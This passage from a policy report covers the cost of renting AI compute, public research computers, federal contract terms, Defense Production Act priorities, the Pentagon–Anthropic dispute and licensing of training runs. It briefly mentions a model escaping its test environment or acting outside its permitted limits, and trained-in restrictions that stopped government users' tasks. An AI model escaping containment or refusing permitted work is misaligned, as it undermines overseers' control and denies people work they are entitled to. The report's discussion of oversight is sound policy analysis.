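| Neocloud transactions, October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | $192 million | $962 million |
| Nebius, on demand, October 2026 | H100 | $4.50 | $316 million | $1.58 billion |
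| Nebius, on demand, October 2026 | B200 | $8.50 | $262 million | $1.31 billion |
| AWS reservation, October 2026 | H100 | $5.97 | $419 million | $2.10 billion |
| AWS GovCloud reservation, August 2026 | B200 | $12.87 | $397 million | $1.99 billion |

The larger run needs five times as many chip-hours. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 162,500 H100s or 71,400 B200s. The last column uses the same hourly price, which is optimistic because few sites in the world could supply that many chips together.

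UCM Core, the main successor to the Pentagon's JWCC contract, has a ceiling of $21.6 billion. At the October transaction rate, the smaller run would use 0.9 percent of that ceiling and the larger run about 4.5 percent. But only hyperscalers can bid for UCM Core, so AWS's prices may be the better guide. At AWS's October price for H100s, the larger run would use 9.7 percent, or about $2.1 billion. The ceiling covers every kind of cloud service for ten years, an average of $2.16 billion a year, so that run would use nearly a full year's average. It would also exceed the $2 billion ceiling shared by all customers of the Interior Department's contract.

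Work around the final run and a minimum lease could each push the bill well above these figures. The Apertus 1.5 project's allocation was about 4.5 times its logged production training. At that ratio, a project that included the $192 million run would cost about $870 million in total. If the provider required a one-year lease, 32,500 H100s would cost $669 million at the one-year rate of $2.35 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis reported for March 2026, compared with $165 million for 90 days at the same rate. An agency with other work for the chips could still get good value from the remaining nine months.

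### Public computers and research programs

Many governments build or sponsor their own computers for researchers. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, at Argonne National Laboratory. It also announced a $1 billion partnership with the chip maker AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Officials said the companies in the AMD partnership would supply the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing time. This arrangement reduces public spending at the start, but the laboratory gets only part of the computing time.

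The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. The program gives American researchers and teachers time on existing public computers and on capacity that companies contribute. This helps many small projects, but the program has no large cluster of its own for a frontier run. Britain's AI Research Resource owns large machines, the biggest of which, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost about £225 million. The British government said in 2025 that it would expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

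The European Union's AI factories combine public supercomputers with technical help for startups and researchers. In 2025 the European Commission proposed much larger "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to attract private investment.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP provides a way to compare these programs. The last column of the table below assumes that one developer gets the whole machine and achieves 40 percent of its peak throughput. The column also treats Isambard-AI's chips as equal to H100s and the South Korean and Argonne chips as equal to B200s.

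| Program | Accelerators | Main users | Status | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | Researchers | In service since 2025 | About 18 months |
| National AI Computing Center, South Korea | 15,000 | Companies, universities, research institutes | Under construction in 2026 | About 3 months |
| Solstice, US | 100,000 | Public researchers | Announced in October 2025 | About 2 weeks |
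| IndiaAI supplier list | More than 38,000, of many types | Startups, academia, public bodies | In service in 2026 | Not possible as one run, because the chips are spread among suppliers |

Public research programs do not normally give one team their largest machine for months. A government that wanted to train a frontier model on Isambard-AI would have to turn away every other user for a year and a half.

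### India's approved suppliers

India's program is the closest foreign counterpart to a US multiple-award contract. The government invites companies to offer accelerator time and puts those that qualify on an approved list. For each type of chip, the lowest bidder joins the list first, and the other bidders can join if they agree to match its price, according to the government's e-governance division (NeGD, 2025). Under JWCC, the four companies can offer different prices for each order, whereas India's suppliers compete on price mainly when they enter the list. A small university in India can therefore order without running its own competition, but suppliers have less reason to cut their prices later.

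The method attracted more accelerators than the 10,000 the government had aimed for. According to an answer to India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025), 14,517 were on offer, at an average of 115 rupees per hour. By October 2026, the list had more than 38,000, according to Digital India. The government also pays up to 40 percent of the cost for eligible users.

IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) lists official prices for March 2026. Eight H100s of the type suited to training cost 1,224 rupees an hour, or 153 rupees each. At about 90 rupees to the dollar, that is $1.70, well below the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis reported for one-year contracts in the same month. At India's price, 70.2 million chip-hours would cost about 10.7 billion rupees, roughly a tenth of the budget for the country's AI program. IndiaAI's *Price Calculator* shows that users can also reserve chips for one,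 six or twelve months.

Pricing each configuration separately has produced some odd results. Eight H200s, which have more memory than H100s, cost less than eight H100s. Eight H100s of a slower type, which plug into ordinary servers, cost 2,008 rupees, 64 percent more than the faster ones. This is probably because each price comes from a different set of bids, and the lowest bidders priced some types more aggressively than others. A low official price is also useful only if suppliers have chips available at that price. When market rents rise, suppliers have a reason to serve other customers first.

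### South Korea's tenders

South Korea wanted a single large center and struggled to find anyone to build it. The first two tenders failed, and in October 2025 the third drew one bid, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium to Build "National AI Computing Center" in Haenam*. The bid came from a group led by the IT company Samsung SDS that included the internet firms Naver and Kakao and the telecom company KT. Digital Today describes a technical review followed by a financial one, in which state lenders judged whether they could support the project with loans and investment.

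The Ministry of Science and ICT finalized the choice of the Samsung SDS consortium to operate the National AI Computing Center in May 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* puts the investment at 2.5 trillion won for 15,000 AI chips, or about 167 million won per chip including the building. Public investment, private investment and state-backed loans fund the project. Work on the site began in August. The government aims to have 15,000 chips by 2028 and more than 50,000 by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *Haenam Poised to Become the 'AI Capital'* (2025).

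The ministry had only one bidder, so it could not compare prices, and a third failure would have caused more delay. The Army's single-bid cloud order left officials in a similar position, but a national computing center ties the government to its partner for much longer than a cloud order, which ends after a few years.

### Rent or own

Renting is usually faster. South Korea's schedule allows more than two years between the third tender and the first 15,000 chips, while an AWS customer can reserve a small cluster weeks ahead. The advantage shrinks for large orders in a tight market. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

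Whether buying costs less than renting depends on how long the owner can keep the machines busy. In September 2026, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported an asking price of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in China, where the highest rent for the same model was 85,000 yuan a month. At that rate, the purchase price equals 40 months of rent. An owner also pays for electricity, a building and staff, so the break-even point comes later. SMM cautions that one quote cannot represent the market. Still, the gap is wide enough that an agency planning a single 90-day run has little reason to buy, while a research program with a permanent queue of users might.

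The standard argument for renting chips used to be that purchased ones become obsolete. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a dollar buys 3.3 times as much performance after three years. Yet old chips became more expensive to rent in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* relays an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that found rents 9 to 143 percent above what steady depreciation over six years would imply. The firm has an interest in the result, since its data came from Ornn, a trading startup that, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, the firm's cryptocurrency arm had funded in June. But SemiAnalysis also reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years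 earlier. Owners can expect useful work from old chips for as long as the shortage lasts.

Rising rental prices are a serious risk for a government that budgets years ahead. AWS's pricing example from March 2025 works out to $3.93 per H100-hour. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) describes the company's second increase of 2026, which took effect in July. By October, the price was $5.97. The 10^26 FLOP run would have cost $276 million at the March 2025 price and costs $419 million at the October 2026 price.

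Locking in a high price is risky too. In November 2026, SpaceX cut its short-term rates for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, as CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports. Analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX was bringing small customers closer to the prices that large ones already paid, and did not see the cut as a collapse. Futures contracts could eventually let providers hedge against price changes and offer agencies steadier rates, but Newcomer reported that month that regulators had not yet approved the contracts planned by two large exchanges.

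Renting also leaves an agency dependent on companies that may want the same chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train their own models, and SpaceX develops the Grok models while renting computing to a rival developer, Anthropic, for a reported $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. When capacity is short, these companies must choose among their own next model, a large private customer and a government order. A reservation with penalties gives the agency some protection, but an informal promise of priority gives very little. An agency that owns its machines avoids this conflict but still has to buy the chips, usually from Nvidia.

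While the Haenam center is under construction, South Korea's science ministry is renting B300 and H100 accelerators for university and institute researchers from July 2026 to March 2027. Samsung SDS (2026) announced that it was the top-ranked supplier in the rental bid, so the company leading the group that builds the permanent center is now also renting the government its temporary capacity.

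## What a government can require as a buyer

An agency that rents accelerators can set conditions in the contract, such as where the machines must be located, who may work on them and what the provider must report after a security breach. Officials write most of these conditions once, as standard clauses, and contracting officers copy them into each contract. A company that sells to several agencies therefore faces the same conditions repeatedly, much as it would face a regulation.

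If a company breaks the terms of its contract, a government buyer can refuse to pay, demand a correction, end the contract or record the poor performance where other agencies will see it, whereas a regulator can fine the company. A company that knowingly bills the government while hiding a serious breach of the contract also risks triple damages under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

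### Terms in federal cloud contracts

A cloud service needs security authorization before an agency puts its data there. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a provider has to show that its service meets a list of security controls, which gets longer as the possible damage from a breach increases. Independent assessors usually test the service, and the provider has to keep supplying evidence afterward. The Defense Department adds its own impact levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and level 6 covers secret information. Agencies generally can't start or keep using a service that lacks the right authorization.

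Approval can take a long time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude received FedRAMP High authorization and approval for impact levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.

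The Pentagon's standard cloud clause also requires providers to keep government data in the United States or its territories, unless a contracting officer approves another place in writing. At levels 4 and 5, only US persons, such as citizens and permanent residents, may have access to the data. It is harder for an inspector to check who maintains the machines than where they are. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skills to judge the work. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work.

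Defense contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. This duty concerns intrusions into systems that handle defense information. It does not clearly cover a training accident, such as a model escaping its test environment, unless the accident also compromises one of those systems. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon.

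For audits, the cloud clause gives officials access to the provider's staff and to any facility that holds government data. GAO can also examine records of larger contracts for three years after final payment. Neither right extends to the provider's other customers, so an auditor can check what the agency's accelerators did but can't inspect a private developer's training run in the same facility.

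According to the district court's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before officials approve it for operations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behavior with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The tests take place after training, too late to inform a decision about whether to continue a training run.

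An agency can end a commercial contract whenever it chooses, but it must pay for completed work and for reasonable charges caused by the termination. An agency that stopped a 90-day training run halfway for its own convenience might still have to pay for much of the remaining reservation. If the company breaks the terms, the agency can end the contract for cause and owes nothing for services it has not accepted. It can also suspend work with a stop-work order, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did with Anthropic in 2026.

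These terms protect the government's data and money, regardless of what the developer is training. An agency could ask for more when it orders compute for a large training run. The last column below lists possible additions, which are not standard federal clauses.

| Subject | What current terms cover | What a training order could add |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Government data and systems | Protection of the model's parameters against theft by foreign states |
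| Incidents | Intrusions into covered systems | Stolen parameters, or a model acting outside its permitted limits |
| Audits | Contract records and government data | Logs of the chips used and the total FLOP |
| Evaluation | Finished models before government use | Tests on checkpoints during training |
| Suspension | The agency's own order | A pause if tests find a specified dangerous ability |

A government buying compute could set terms such as the registration check that the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlined. These terms would be fairly easy to apply to a model that the government trains for itself, but asking a provider to apply them to all its customers would be much harder.

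### Federal rules for buying AI

Recent federal purchasing rules from the Office of Management and Budget deal mostly with AI models and the data they process. In April 2025, its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) directed agencies to use AI to improve public services. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, requires contract terms that keep vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent and that help agencies move their data and models to another supplier. The White House (2025) presented the two memoranda as a way to remove unnecessary bureaucracy and support a competitive American market.

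The rules became more specific in December 2025, when *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies instructions for buying large language models. The memorandum carries out Executive Order 14319, which requires these models to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to correct a violation, the order also makes the vendor pay to remove its system. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to revise their policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Exemptions include models that a contractor uses only incidentally for administration.

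The Department of Energy (2026) then turned the memorandum into mandatory instructions for its contracting officers, including those who buy for the nuclear weapons program. The presidential policy reached individual contracts in less than a year, without a new statute. Checking compliance may be the weak point. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own systems and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. The policy also expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director intervenes (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*).

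In March 2026, GSA, the central buying agency, drafted a broader clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It was meant for every contract for AI capabilities on GSA's Schedules, standing contracts that many agencies use. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned that the clause would override other contract terms on AI, including the seller's own commercial license. The draft met heavy opposition from industry, though the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) endorsed the general aim of safeguards.

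GSA published a narrower version of the clause on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes new protections for sellers, including an exception for trade secrets, a cap on removal costs, and written notice with a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. The clause was still a proposal in July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins reviewed it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). It concerns government data in large language models, so it probably would not apply to a contract for accelerators alone.

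### Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) describes two powers the government has under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Officials can give a defense order a priority rating, which requires a company to put that order before its other work. They can also issue allocations, which control how companies distribute materials, services or facilities.

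Rated orders are routine in military purchasing. GAO's *Defense Production Act* counts more than 2.5 million that selected agencies placed from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, for products such as aircraft and ships. Each order states its rating and a required delivery date. Orders with the highest rating, DX, take priority over those with the ordinary rating, DO, and both take priority over unrated orders. A company normally has to accept a rated order for something it already sells, and it can't charge more than it would charge other customers. If it has to delay private orders to comply, the Defense Production Act protects it from claims over the delay. Willfully violating the act is a crime.

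Ratings could probably cover accelerators and servers, which are manufactured goods like many others that the military buys. They are less certain to cover rented compute, though the act applies to services as well as materials. Suppose the Army placed a rated order for 32,500 H100s for 90 days with a provider that had promised them to private developers. If the order was valid, the provider would have to delay those customers' work as far as necessary to meet the Army's dates. But the rating would not help if no provider had enough connected chips.

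Officials would also have to show that the run promoted national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)* explains that other agencies, foreign governments and companies can get permission to place rated orders, but only after the Department of Defense, Homeland Security or Energy finds a defense need. A model for military cyber defense might qualify more easily than a university's language model. Congress renews most of the Defense Production Act for limited periods. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* lists amending the act's definitions as an option, which could settle whether the act covers rented compute.

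The government could also affect training compute through the electricity supply. *Trump's DPA Play*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a March 2026 executive order that expanded the Energy Department's authority under Title I of the Defense Production Act, and presidential decisions in April that covered grid equipment and other energy infrastructure. In August, the department's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026) assigned responsibilities for using these powers in emergencies and at other times. A priority rating on an order for transformers could speed up one data center and delay another that needed the same equipment.

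It is less clear whether officials could use a rating to change what a company sells. The regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. An AI developer could argue that its usage limits are part of those terms, and the government could reply that defense needs override them. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic for this purpose.

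### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked the company to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar term in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

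Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Hegseth objected to a supplier holding a veto over the department. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

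Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in the supporting memo that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during military operations. He also accused the company of seeking a role in approving operations, showing growing hostility in the press, and questioning Claude's use in an operation.

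Anthropic sued in California and Washington. It said it had no way to access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government could simply decline to buy an unsuitable model. But the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or set conditions on critical technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

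The two courts reached different results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| View of the speech claim | Officials punished Anthropic for criticizing the government | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |

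In California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence of a backdoor in the record. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential shortly before he called it a danger, and that the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled that officials had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors stop unrelated business with the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

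The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on whether Anthropic could "manipulate" its product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, under the majority's reading, training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation even if the company has no bad motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority worried a defense system supported by Claude might not work as expected. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

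The courts also saw the restrictions differently. Lin treated the Pentagon's usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. She noted that the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial version of Claude. The Washington majority gave more weight to Anthropic's acknowledgment that it trains restrictions into its models, and to cases where those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks.

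The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. It does not ban Claude across the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) judged a rehearing likely. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

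The case could affect companies that rent out accelerators. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same power against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A compute provider can cut off a customer during a training run, which gives it more direct control than Anthropic had over a deployed model. The ruling does not settle whether a provider's right to suspend service for misuse would count as a supply-chain risk.

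### How much leverage the government has

The government's bargaining power depends partly on how much of a supplier's business it provides. JWCC, the Pentagon's main cloud contract, had generated about $3.9 billion in orders since 2022. That is about 0.5 percent of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 alone, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware.

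| Government demand | Average per year | Compared with $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| JWCC orders since 2022 | About $1 billion | 0.14 percent |
| UCM Core, if agencies order up to the ceiling | $2.16 billion | 0.3 percent |
| All federal cloud contracts, by GAO's estimate | More than $10 billion | At least 1.4 percent |

The comparison is rough because JWCC orders are revenue for the companies, while the $725 billion is investment spending. The $725 billion also includes Meta, which has no JWCC contract, and excludes Oracle, which has one. Still, private demand is far larger. Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for computing, which would exceed the JWCC total in less than six weeks.

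Suppliers will probably accept terms that affect only their government business. AWS can apply special staffing and security rules in its GovCloud regions and charge government customers for the extra work. A term that applied to every customer, such as government tests of any large model trained in AWS data centers, could cost the company more than it earns from federal contracts. AWS could then raise its price or let a competitor take the order.

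The government has more power over a small provider that built a secure facility mainly for one agency, and over a company whose rivals are willing to accept a term it rejects. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal as the relationship with Anthropic broke down.

An exclusion can cost a supplier far more than the value of the contract. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement averaged at most $100 million a year, but the company told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, as defense contractors and other customers with military ties left. Anthropic kept the two restrictions despite that risk.

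### Contract terms as a substitute for regulation

One argument for regulating through purchases is that it can be fast. Agencies already have the power to decide what they buy, and OMB's December 2025 memorandum gave them only three months to change their policies. Another is that standards can spread beyond the original buyer. A nonprofit created StateRAMP, now GovRAMP, to apply a system modeled on FedRAMP to state and local purchases. A provider that has already paid for security controls can also offer them to private customers.

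Contract terms apply only to companies that choose to sell to the government. Compliance costs also favor companies that already have authorization and staff who know the rules. A new compute provider may have to spend heavily before it knows whether any agency will place an order.

Purchasing rules can also bypass the public rulemaking process. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA released its March draft through a contract update with a very short comment period, outside the usual rulemaking procedure. Companies still had enough influence to win major changes. People who don't sell to the government but could be harmed by an unsafe model had less reason to follow the update.

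Officials do not always use their buying power to make AI safer. A future agency could require more testing of large training runs, but in the Anthropic dispute the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions than its supplier did. *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Washington decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, so the public may hear less about them.

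## How a license works

A license, unlike a contract condition, starts with a law that bans an activity for everyone. An agency then lifts the ban for applicants who meet a standard. In the United States, for example, nobody may build a commercial nuclear power plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### The parts of a license

The prohibition defines the forbidden act, and the trigger sets the point at which the ban applies. A ban on training AI models needs a trigger because students train small ones on laptops, whereas a ban on building reactors hardly needs one because nobody builds a reactor by accident. A trigger based on quantity gives people a reason to stay just below it. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), for example, sets the application fee for using radioactive material in certain industrial irradiators at $7,900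 up to 10,000 curies and $75,100 above that. A developer could similarly stop a training run just short of a threshold or split it into two runs that each fall below it.

The law must also specify who has to apply for a license. If it names only the developer, a compute provider has no duty to check whether its customer has a license. If a subsidiary can apply, later fines may fall on a company with few assets. The reactor company TerraPower holds its construction permit through a subsidiary, US SFR Owner, as Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports.

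An applicant for a reactor construction permit has to submit a preliminary safety analysis that describes the plant and the limits on its operation, under the rules in eCFR's *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information*. TerraPower's application ran to 14,000 pages and followed years of meetings with officials, according to Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process*. Officials have little to check if the list of requirements is vague, but a very long list keeps out companies that can't afford the paperwork.

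Officials then compare the application with a standard. The NRC, for example, needs "reasonable assurance" that a reactor will not endanger the public before the reactor can operate. This standard requires more than a complete file, which a dangerous project could also submit, but less than proof that no accident could ever happen, which no applicant could provide.

If a licensing deadline runs from the day an agency accepts an application, the agency can meet it by taking longer to accept applications. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, applied for a construction permit on March 31, 2025. On May 12, the NRC finished checking that the application was complete, and it issued the permit on November 9, 2026. In Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and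 Dow project*, the agency's chairman says it kept to the 18-month schedule. That is true counting from May 12, but Long Mott waited more than 19 months from the day it applied.

Fees also affect how fast an agency works. The NRC bills applicants $337 an hour for most reviews, which gives it little financial reason to hurry. For applications accepted since October 1, 2026, it must set a maximum charge at the start and can raise it only if the applicant causes a serious delay. Its staff guide, *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026), lists late or incomplete answers as possible examples. The cap protects applicants from an open-ended bill, but officials who have used up the hours it covers may feel pressure to approve the application.

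Conditions set out what the license holder must keep doing after approval, and inspectors check that it does. The NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, with at least two at each. Without inspection, an agency learns only what the holder chooses to report. There also needs to be a quick way to change the conditions, or the holder may have to follow terms that no longer make sense.

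If something goes wrong, the agency may need to suspend the license before it holds a hearing, because a 90-day training run could finish while lawyers argue about whether to stop it. Permanent revocation is too severe for most violations, so an agency with no milder penalty may do nothing. Fines have to be large compared with what the violator gains. A $1 million fine would add only about half a percent to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, which is $192 million at October 2026 neocloud prices.

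An appeal protects applicants against arbitrary refusals, and outsiders may want to challenge approvals. The NRC (2025), for example, scheduled a licensing board hearing on challenges to Long Mott's application. Automatically stopping a project whenever someone challenged it would let opponents delay it for years without winning, but if no challenge could stop it, they might win only after the reactor was running.

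### Registration, notification, certification and exemption

Governments also have lighter tools than licenses. The NRC's own rules contain an example of each.

| Tool | What it means | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| License | The agency must give permission before the activity starts | A permit to build a reactor |
| Registration | The owner or user joins an official list | A company pays $900 to register certain devices that contain radioactive material |
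| Notification | Someone tells the agency about an event | The operator of a small modular reactor reports that startup tests are complete |
| Certification | The agency confirms that a product or design meets a standard | The NRC approves a reactor design that several builders can then use |
| General exemption | Anyone who fits the description can act without applying | A household uses a smoke detector that contains a tiny radioactive source |

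Registration works much like a license if an agency can refuse to register someone. Under the UN Scientific Advisory Board's registration system, for example, an official who could refuse registration could prevent a training run.

### Reactors, drugs and aircraft

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as models for approving AI. All three put the burden of proof on the applicant, but they test different things at different times.

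| | Nuclear reactor | New drug | Aircraft type |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant tests or analyzes | The design and site, then the finished plant | Effects on animals, then on people | The design, parts and flying prototypes |
| When the agency decides | Before construction and again before operation | Before human trials and again before sale | Before the aircraft enters service |
| Time | 18-month limit for a decision on a new reactor | Review goal of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, after a 60-day initial check | Five to nine years for a new type, by the FAA's account |
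| Agency fee | Up to $18.3 million for a construction permit and $21.7 million for an operating license | $4.6 million for an application with clinical data | None for work in the United States |
| What the applicant must prove | Reasonable assurance of safety | Safety, and substantial evidence that the drug works | Compliance with airworthiness standards |

The FDA's and FAA's times are not directly comparable. The FDA's ten months cover only its review of a finished application, after trials that usually take years. The FAA's figure covers the whole certification process, during which the manufacturer is still testing the aircraft.

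A reactor developer traditionally needs a construction permit and then an operating license. The industry association NEI says companies worried about spending heavily on a plant and then being unable to open it. In 1989 the NRC created a combined license to reduce that risk, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The combined license settles more questions before construction, so the applicant needs a more complete design at the start. Its maximum fee is $30.1 million, compared with about $40 million for the two separate approvals. Developers of advanced reactors pay roughly half these amounts.

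The fees roughly indicate how many staff a licensing agency needs. At $337 an hour, $18.3 million pays for about 54,000 hours of work. The NRC assumes that an employee spends 1,481 hours a year directly on such tasks, so one construction permit could take up to 37 years of staff time, ignoring the cost of contractors.

Drug companies begin with laboratory and animal tests. They then ask the FDA for permission to test the drug on people, and can usually start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Early trials give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to check its safety. Later trials involve hundreds or thousands of patients and measure whether it works. At each stage, the company uses evidence from a smaller group to justify exposing a larger one. The application fee, listed for fiscal year 2027 in the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, is usually small compared with the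 cost of these trials.

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate for its design and a production certificate to build copies of it. The FAA lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail. The FAA certified it in 2017, and two of the planes crashed within the next two years, killing 346 people. During development, Boeing had expanded the role of a flight-control system that contributed to both crashes, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the change.

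An AI licensing agency would be tempted to delegate in the same way. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) notes that machine learning expertise is concentrated in companies and universities and scarce in government. If the agency relied on developers' employees to test models, it would also need a firm rule on reporting changes, since developers often adjust the data and methods during a training run.

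### Applying the parts to a training run

The table below shows what a training license could contain.

| Part | Possible term for a training run |
|---|---|
| Prohibition and trigger | No training run above a set number of FLOP without a license |
| Applicant | The developer, with a separate license for the data center |
| What the applicant must show | Security, a testing plan and written rules for stopping |
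| Standard | Reasonable assurance that the developer can prevent theft and stop a dangerous run |
| Deadline | A decision before the reserved accelerators become available |
| Conditions | Logs of the FLOP used, limits on access and regular tests |
| Inspection | Access to the data center, logs and saved copies of the model |
| Suspension | An immediate pause, with the saved copies locked away |
| Penalties | Fines based on the cost of the run, and loss of the license for serious violations |
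| Appeal | A hearing within days, while the run stays paused |

Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI as examples of the two kinds of applicant. Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Each company would be responsible for the part it controls.

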